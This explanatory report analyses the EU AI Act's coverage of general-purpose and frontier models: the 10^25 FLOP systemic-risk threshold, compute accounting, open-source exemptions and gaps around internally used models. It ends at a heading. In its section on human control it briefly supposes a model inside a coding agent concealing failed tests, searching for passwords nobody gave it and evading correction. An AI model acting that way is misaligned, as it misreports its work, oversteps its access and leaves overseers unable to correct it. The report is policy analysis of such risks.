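# How far European Union AI rules cover general-purpose and frontier models and keep them under human control

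## What the AI Act regulates and what human control means

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages until August 2028. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and border control, and makes companies disclose when people are dealing with a machine. During negotiations on the bill, lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many different products. Large language models are the usual example. People in the field call the most capable general-purpose models frontier models. The Act doesn't use that term, but it places extra safety duties on providers of models in its own top category,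 general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

### A law about products

Most of the Act is product law. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes it as a hybrid, mostly about product safety and standardisation, with some provisions on fundamental rights. The Act's main legal basis is the treaty article on harmonising the internal market. *Recital 9* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) ties the rules for high-risk AI to the New Legislative Framework, the common EU scheme for selling goods such as toys and medical devices. Under that scheme, a manufacturer checks its product against the legal requirements before sale and affixes the CE marking to declare that it conforms. Market surveillance authorities can later order the product off the market if it does not conform.

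The AI Act is a product law, and its usual trigger is "placing on the market", which the European Commission's edition of *Article 3* defines as first making a system or model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. This includes making a model available for download or through an API, which lets other software send requests to it. AI systems have a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes a provider's own first use of a system in the EU. That definition mentions only systems, so placing on the market is the only trigger for general-purpose AI models.

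*Article 2*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to providers regardless of nationality, so an American company that sells access to a model in Europe owes the same duties as a French one. The article excludes systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is therefore hard to tell whether the Act covers models that are still in training or testing, or that are used only inside the company that built them.

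The AI Act's requirements for an AI system depend on its risk, which depends mostly on what the system is for. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Systems that are not banned can be classed as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists existing product laws, and AI that acts as a safety component in a product under those laws can qualify, as in robot-assisted surgery. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas of use, with examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must manage risks, keep logs, control data quality and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes face lighter transparency duties, and all other systems have no duties under this scheme. The European Commission's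 *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate from the time of the proposal that 85% of AI systems would fall into that last group.

General-purpose models fit badly into such a scheme because, as Gstrein and colleagues point out, a model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus has no single intended purpose by which to rank it. The Act therefore regulates these models in a separate chapter, whatever their eventual use. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, a class the Act identifies partly by the amount of computation used in training, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Most of these companies have signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to do so.

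### The model and the system built on it

The two sets of rules apply to different things, as a coding agent shows. Its core is a language model, a very large set of numerical parameters that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file on its own. A company turns it into a coding agent by adding software: a window where a programmer types requests, tools for reading files and running commands, a loop that feeds the result of each command back into the model, and permissions that determine which folders and networks the agent may access. The agent can then change a company's code, run the tests and try again when they fail.

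In the Act's terms, the language model is a general-purpose AI model and the coding agent is an AI system. *Recital 97*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. The rules for models still apply once the model is part of a system. If one company makes both the model and the agent, it is the provider of both and has both sets of duties. If another firm licenses the model and builds the agent on it, that firm is the provider of the system, and the model's maker remains the provider of the model. A bank whose programmers use the agent at work is a deployer.

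The European Commission says the existing definitions are enough to cover agents, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, though it calls its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) disagrees in part, arguing that agents fit neither the high-risk category nor the model category neatly, because they work on their own across changing tasks and much of the risk comes from how the deployer sets them up. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of that project, which the think tank CERRE published.) Both can be right. The definitions do cover the coding agent, but an agent sold for ordinary programming matches none of the high-risk uses that the Commission gives as examples, so on the system side it mainly has to respect the bans and the transparency duties.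 Any heavier safety duties come from the model underneath.

### How general-purpose models entered the bill

The European Commission's proposal for the Act in April 2021 set rules for AI systems but none for general-purpose AI, and for some time the member states meant to keep it that way. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) describes a draft from that November, when Slovenia chaired the talks among governments in the Council. The draft excluded general-purpose AI unless somebody used it in a high-risk application, on the grounds that it has no intended purpose as the law defines the term. France held the chair next and reversed this approach. Its text applied some duties to general-purpose AI that might be used in a high-risk way, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

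The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022. It left a later implementing act to specify how the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose systems, according to *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council settled its position, and by January 2023 the service had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 was the first to take full account of the new models.

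In the last round of negotiation, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models only. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported in November 2023 that several governments, including France and Germany, opposed this tiered approach. Negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour session, and the final Act kept a tiered approach, with one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a second for those with systemic risk. This history explains much of the law's structure. Legislators designed its basic rules for systems with a known use, then added the rules for models alongside them in about a year.

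### When the rules apply

The Act's parts have different starting dates, and the AI Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, moved some of them (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The table takes the legislative steps from European Sources Online and the dates now in force from *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, without rules on general-purpose AI |
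| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on a compromise text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the model duties; transparency duties apply |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban applies, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
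| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in the products of Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

For a year, model providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The European Commission's note *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes that year as one of "technical compliance dialogues" between the companies and its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand information and access to a model, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

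The high-risk duties, which include human oversight, are the ones that were delayed, chiefly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. In December 2026, the Act's only general requirement that people be able to watch over an AI system and stop it is still a year away from applying to any system. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start will be covered only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

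### Three kinds of human control

Human control of AI can mean quite different things, and a law may secure one kind of control without addressing another. The example of the coding agent helps to distinguish them.

A programmer who watches an agent work, reads the change it proposes, and rejects it or halts the run is exercising what the Act calls human oversight. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's answers. *Recital 73*, on Mishcon de Reya's site, adds that, where appropriate, the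 system should have built-in constraints that it cannot itself override. These provisions all concern a particular system in a particular place of use, and the person with the stop button usually works for the deployer.

The company that trained the model needs a different kind of control. Suppose the model inside the coding agent conceals failed tests or searches for passwords that nobody gave it. The programmer can end her own session, but she cannot retrain the model, and it may be running in a hundred thousand other sessions. Only the developer can find the cause, change the model's behaviour or shut down access everywhere. This control depends on the developer noticing the problem, the correction working, and the model doing nothing to evade it. A developer that has released its model's parameters for download has given up part of this control, since it cannot recall the copies. Losing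 the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model is usually called loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists it among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, alongside cyber offence and chemical or biological incidents. The Act therefore covers developer control through the duties on models, which have little to do with Article 14.

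Human control can also mean society's ability to decide where AI goes. Society could lose that ability even if every programmer supervised her agent properly and every developer could switch its model off. Software, research and public administration might depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do more harm than any government could accept, or a handful of executives might control the switch. Time matters more here than it does for the programmer or the developer, because rules that are adequate for today's models may be useless for those of two years from now. The Act comes nearest to this concern in Article 3, where the definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "society as a whole". But the definition ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so it does not easily cover a dependence that builds up slowly across many models and firms.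 To keep the Act up to date, the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year, and the threshold above which the law presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Other changes to the Act generally need new legislation.

This raises two questions about the Act and the law around it. Do the rules cover the most capable models, including versions their developers have not released? And do they protect all three kinds of human control: the user's control over a system in use, the developer's control over its own model, and society's control over the course of AI as it improves?

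## Which models carry the extra duties

The Act's extra safety duties bind only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, so whether these duties cover the most capable models depends first on how a model enters that class. Classification depends mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. The law presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. A model below that threshold stays out unless the European Commission decides to include it.

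### When a model counts as general-purpose

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It requires "significant generality" but sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because recital 98 of the Act treats a billion parameters as a mark of generality, and training a model of that size on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's eight reference models, which have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

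The definition overrides the rule of thumb. A model trained only to transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while a smaller model can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, The Stack reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had found at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. Most of these are far too small to carry the extra duties.

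### The line at 10^25

The European Commission's *Article 51*, in an edition current to 27 July 2026, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is that the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets the first condition until the provider shows otherwise. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability, but a developer can work it out easily, and before training has finished.

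For a standard language model, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

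Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold, and Epoch AI gives the same estimate. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would use 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, even though it was trained on more text.

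The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network, and the unused parameters add almost nothing to the training compute. A trillion-parameter model that uses 30 billion parameters per token therefore also takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens.

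Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The guidelines apply this method to a model trained on Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP is about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks. Either method must be accurate to within 30%. Every operation counts the same whatever its numerical precision, so training at lower precision does not reduce the total.

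### What goes into the total

The presumption is based on cumulative compute, which includes more than the main training run. As a general rule, the European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and certainly any that updates its parameters. If they merge existing models or start from one, they should also count the compute used to create any existing model they use.

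Providers must count the compute spent generating synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, even for samples they discard. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. If the data is publicly accessible, the compute spent generating it doesn't count, because the data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The guidelines also exclude compute spent on safety evaluations and failed experiments. In distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, they exclude the compute that trained the large model.

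The guidelines have no separate rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. The parameter updates clearly count. The attempts can take more compute than the updates, and they resemble unpublished synthetic data, which suggests that a provider should count them too, including failed ones. The guidelines exclude the training of the reward model that grades the attempts. A provider that counted only the updates would report a lower total, and the guidelines do not expressly rule that out. This gap matters more as developers devote more of their training compute to reinforcement learning.

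### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52(1), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition or it learns that the model will. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the run starts, and notice can arrive months before there is a product. According to Recital 112, reproduced on the consultancy DATUREX's site, early notice is useful partly because a model may be harder to bring into compliance once its provider has released it as open source. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, since later fine-tuning can bring the total above it.

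A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model should not be classed as posing systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must concern the model's capabilities, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Safeguards don't count, because the European Commission considers that a model with good mitigations still poses systemic risk, which the provider must keep managing. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, the duties stop then, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

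The Commission judges high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day, not against a fixed level. A model that would have led the field in 2024 can be well behind it in 2026, and its provider then has a fair case for removing it from the class that carries the extra duties. Yet the model can still help someone with a cyberattack as much as it could before better models existed.

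Designation works in the opposite direction and can bring in a model below the line. The Commission must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or indications of it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
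- reach in the internal market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

The Commission can start this procedure itself or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that supports the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the class. The panel has to give reasons, but the Commission decides whether to classify the model. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only on new grounds. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

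Although Article 51 appears to put capability first, in practice the provider of a small but very capable model does not automatically owe the safety duties. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers of models below 10^25 FLOP need not notify the Commission or comply with those duties unless it designates their model. Above that threshold, the duties start when the model meets the condition. For a designated model below it, they start only when the provider learns of the decision, so a very capable small model could be on sale for months before they apply.

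### Companies that modify someone else's model

The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. Later fine-tuning therefore counts toward the model's total training compute, but a new release may also share the grace period until August 2027 if it was developed from a model that was on the market before August 2025.

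A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, this happens when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They suggest treating a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore lower the threshold for companies that modify its model.

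A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to become a provider has duties only for what it changed, mainly documenting the change and the new data. If the original model was in the class with systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to be in it too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. Further training can also push a model over the compute threshold for that class. Suppose the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company trains it further with 3 × 10^24. The added compute is more than a third of the original amount, so the second company becomes a provider, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 puts its model above the threshold.

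In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. That is sensible for most fine-tuning, since a firm that adapts a model to insurance claims should not have to assess its usefulness for biological weapons. But compute is a poor measure of a change in risk. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the model's training compute, so the indicative threshold suggests that whoever does it is not a provider. The broader wording about systemic risk would still let the Commission treat them as one.

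A company can become the provider of a model it neither trained nor changed in one case. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from the model's distribution and use, but the company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, the guidelines treat the company as the model's provider.

### How far the open-source exemption goes

The Act exempts some open-source providers from keeping technical documentation for authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still meet the duties on copyright and the training summary. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

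For the exemption, the European Commission requires downloadable weights, public information on the model's architecture and use, and a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it restricts use to research or requires companies with very many users to agree to separate terms, but it may set proportionate limits on dangerous uses. The provider cannot charge for the model, or offer it only on its own platform for a fee or with advertising, but it may sell optional support.

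Openness does not change how the law classifies frontier models. The provider of an open model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as the provider of a closed one, but fewer means of meeting them after release. The provider of an open model below that threshold may have no safety duties even if the model is quite capable, and if the Commission designates the model later, copies will already have been distributed.

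### Whether the line keeps pace with progress

A fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year. In February 2025, before the model duties applied, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) said that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining compute thresholds. These developments do not all have the same remedy.

Better training methods let a developer reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. Epoch AI estimates unknown training compute from benchmark scores, and its check of that method included an example. Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the EU line, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, above it. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so this one case proves little, but it shows how a model can be below the line by compute and above it by performance.

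Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which are amendments it makes without a full legislative procedure, when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can change the compute threshold or add benchmarks and other indicators. Adding indicators is the better way to cover efficient models, because lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also bring in many inefficient models that are nowhere near the frontier.

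Distillation has a stranger effect, because the compute used to train the parent model does not count toward the new model's total, but the compute used to generate unpublished training data does. The table shows the effect for the model above with 30 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, assuming that a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B wrote some of its training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since the parameters are not updated afterwards.

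| Training data | Compute that counts | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| 5 trillion unpublished tokens from the large model | 7.7 × 10^24 | No |
| All 20 trillion tokens unpublished and from the large model | 2.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| All 20 trillion from the large model, but published | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

The last two rows describe the same model with the same abilities. It crosses the threshold only through very heavy use of private synthetic data, and would fall back below it if the data were published. If one company makes both the large and the small model, the Commission might treat them as a single model, since it interprets "model" broadly. The guidelines list distillation among the things that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, but they do not settle the question. If a different company makes the small model, the obvious remedy is to designate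 it based on benchmark results.

The threshold doesn't count computation done after training, when a model is in use. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and agents may run for hours, so the same trained parameters achieve more when the user pays for more computation. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their scores, though it judged that the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25. The trend towards more computation during use has continued. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

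Raising or lowering the training compute threshold would not measure this. Annex XIII comes closer, and the European Commission acknowledges that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for designation. The Act therefore provides a legal way to address each of these developments. For the last, and largely for distillation, this depends on officials noticing a particular model, gathering evidence on it and deciding whether to designate it before its successor comes out.

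### How many models are above the line

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models whose training compute it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it could not rule out as reaching that level. They came from twelve developers, of which France's Mistral was the only European one. Developers publish little about their training, and Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. The list is also not a count of models with duties under the Act, because it covers the whole world and includes one model, Llama 4 Behemoth, that was still in training. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* mentions the duty to notify but gives no count of notifications.

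The number of models above the EU line has almost certainly grown since mid-2025. In a separate projection, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU line, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first in its data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. If the projection holds, about as many models will be above ten times the line at the start of 2027 as Epoch AI had found above the line itself in mid-2025. Legislators meant the class for the most advanced models, but it increasingly includes models that are no longer among them.

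Governments noticed this before the duties applied. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported that France wanted the threshold, criteria and indicators updated by August 2025. That July, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, wrote that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also backed a revision. A higher threshold would relieve companies whose large models have fallen behind, but it would also exclude more of the small models that are as capable as large ones.

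By spring 2026, the Commission had still not changed the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing a report by the news service MLex, describes an internal note from February that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 left the threshold at 10^25.

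## Whether the rules reach models in training, testing and internal use

A company can train a model far above 10^25 FLOP and still have few or no duties under the AI Act. The safety duties fall on providers, and a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI model only by placing it on the EU market. It could use the model internally for a long time before that, or never release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

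A model can be riskier inside the company that developed it than outside. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies can also give internal systems permissions that no customer gets, such as editing experimental code or starting training runs.

### What the text covers and leaves out

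The table of relevant provisions is based on the text of Article 2 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* and the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63).

| Provision | Effect | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(1)(a) | Covers providers that place on the EU market, wherever they are based | Yes | Yes |
| 2(1)(a) | Covers providers that put into service in the EU | Yes | No |
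| 2(1)(b) | Covers deployers in the EU | Yes | No |
| 2(1)(c) | Covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output is used in the EU | Yes | No |
| 2(6) | Excludes anything developed and put into service solely for scientific research | Yes | Yes |
| 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before market entry or service, except real-world testing | Yes | Yes |
| 3(63) | Excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market entry | No | Yes |

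Most of the conditions that bring something under the AI Act apply only to AI systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models. An internal coding agent may well count as a system put into service, but its developer has systemic-risk duties only if the model inside the agent also counts as placed on the market.

Recital 97 connects the two. Recitals explain the articles of an EU law but are not binding rules themselves, and this one, reproduced on euaiact.com, points in several directions:

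- The duties for models start once a model is on the market.
- If a provider builds its own model into its own system, and then sells that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties do not apply to a model used in purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.
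- The definition leaves out models used before market entry solely for research, development and prototyping.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reads the exception for internal processes together with the sentence on systemic risk, so that a company can use the exception only if its model does not have systemic risk. Under this reading, frontier developers cannot use the exception, but it does not settle whether the rules cover their unreleased models, because "always" in the sentence on systemic risk could mean only that no exception applies once a model is on the market.

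### The argument for covering internal use

Pistillo says it is an open question whether the Act applies to internal use, but argues that it covers most internal use. All three premises of the argument are open to objection.

Under Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act, putting an AI system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act does not define "supply", but in other EU product laws the word means making something available, and the Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on who uses it. On this reading, a developer that gives its engineers in Paris an internal coding agent has put that agent into service.

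The claim that internal use counts as putting a system into service is the safest of the premises, because the Act refers to "own use". A sceptic would still object that a company cannot supply a system to itself. The Act also defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in instructions and sales material, which an internal tool may not have. Pistillo replies that if a company means its staff to use a system, internal use is the intended purpose. The premise has little effect alone, because putting a system into service brings few duties if the system is not high-risk, and a coding agent for ordinary programming is not.

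Pistillo relies on recital 97 to extend the argument from AI systems to models. The models that developers use internally are often their most capable general-purpose ones. Such a model needs tools, data and permissions to do useful work, and adding them turns it into an AI system. Once the company puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market under the recital, and the duties for models apply. Only a model that nobody had built into a system would fall outside those duties.

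However, Article 2(1)(a) does not provide for this. Legislators included "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models in the same sentence. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot depart from it. Pistillo cites that case law both to rely on recital 97 and to set aside recital 109, which would exempt more research than Article 2(6) does. An opponent could set aside recital 97 on the same ground.

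Much therefore depends on whether "placing on the market" can include internal use. Pistillo suggests that it can, because a 2023 EU regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business, but admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The Commission's guidelines give the reading some support. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists their examples of placing a model on the market, which include using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo quotes only the words "used for internal processes", which makes the example look broader than it is.

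Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but miss the most capable ones. But a critic could consistently accept that the Act covers both kinds of system and deny only that it imposes separate duties for the model inside.

The remaining premise is that the exception for scientific research is narrow. Article 2(6) exempts a system or model only if a company develops it specifically for scientific research and puts it into service for that purpose alone. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo interprets the distinction using REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production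 in a pilot plant is product-oriented. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can study the misbehaviour, would be scientific. An AI system that improves the training of commercial models, or uses the chips more efficiently, would be doing product-oriented research, so the Act would apply to it.

The analogy is weak, as Pistillo partly acknowledges. Scientific research can be enormous in scale, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Purpose does not clearly separate research from commercial development either, because a new learning method can be a scientific result and also end up in the next commercial model. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* finds the same difficulty in both research exemptions, along with some potential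 for misuse. Academics worry instead that the Act could cover their own work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a paper may be liable under the Act. If so, a university group that publishes a small model could face more legal risk than a company that keeps a far more capable one private.

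Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they enter the market, and this is a bigger obstacle to Pistillo's argument than the scientific exception. The research need not be scientific, and the article does not repeat the recital's condition that it be the sole purpose. Using an unreleased model to build its successor seems to fit the exclusion exactly. Pistillo answers that the period before market entry ends when the company puts the model into service as part of a system. This answer also relies on recital 97, so the case for model duties rests largely on one sentence of a recital. Coverage is the better reading for a model with systemic risk that a company depends on to run its products, because that sentence, the Commission's example and the word "always" all support it. The definition favours the company if a few researchers are still trying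 out the model.

### What regulators would know about internal models

Even if Pistillo is right, regulators may be unable to apply the rules. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the EU rules with two American state laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They found the same gaps in all four: unclear scope, assessments that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators who lack information. They follow Pistillo's memorandum on the scope of the EU rules, so their agreement is not independent support for it.

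| Law | Scope | Reassessment | What regulators learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Internal use probably covered, by inference | When a model changes materially, in the provider's judgement | Detailed reports on models placed on the market; otherwise a general safety framework and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Internal use named, but "extensive" use undefined | At intervals, plus changes the company considers substantial | Summaries of risk, without the underlying data |
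| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a register of developers |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Enforcement only once a model leaves the developer | Built around a single moment of deployment | Code and model weights on request |

The state laws explicitly cover internal use and require large developers to report on it, whereas lawyers have to infer the EU's coverage from definitions. The federal bill is weaker on internal use because it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Its ban on non-compliant deployment therefore does not apply to a model the developer keeps in-house.

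The gap in assessment arises because a company can keep changing an internal model without releasing a new version. It might evaluate a model in January, train it further on the company's own code in February, and connect it to other agents in March. Each change could seem unimportant on its own. The EU's Code of Practice handles this better than a fixed schedule would, because signatories must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, for example through new tools or more computation during use. But the provider decides which changes are material, and Kwon and Casper identify nobody outside the company who could check that decision.

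The third gap they identify is circular. To establish that the law applies to a model, a regulator must know that the model exists and roughly how capable it is, but it may have no power to demand this information until the law applies. A model used only by staff also doesn't attract the complaints, press coverage and independent tests that products on sale do.

Kwon and Casper say that the AI Office would not receive the Code's detailed reports on internal models, because signatories owe those reports only when they place a model on the market. Yet they also accept that most internal models count as placed on the market under recital 97. If they are right about that, signatories should owe reports on those models too. In practice, companies may still not submit them, since no developer has an obvious reason to adopt the stricter interpretation voluntarily.

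### The Commission's lifecycle and the research exemption

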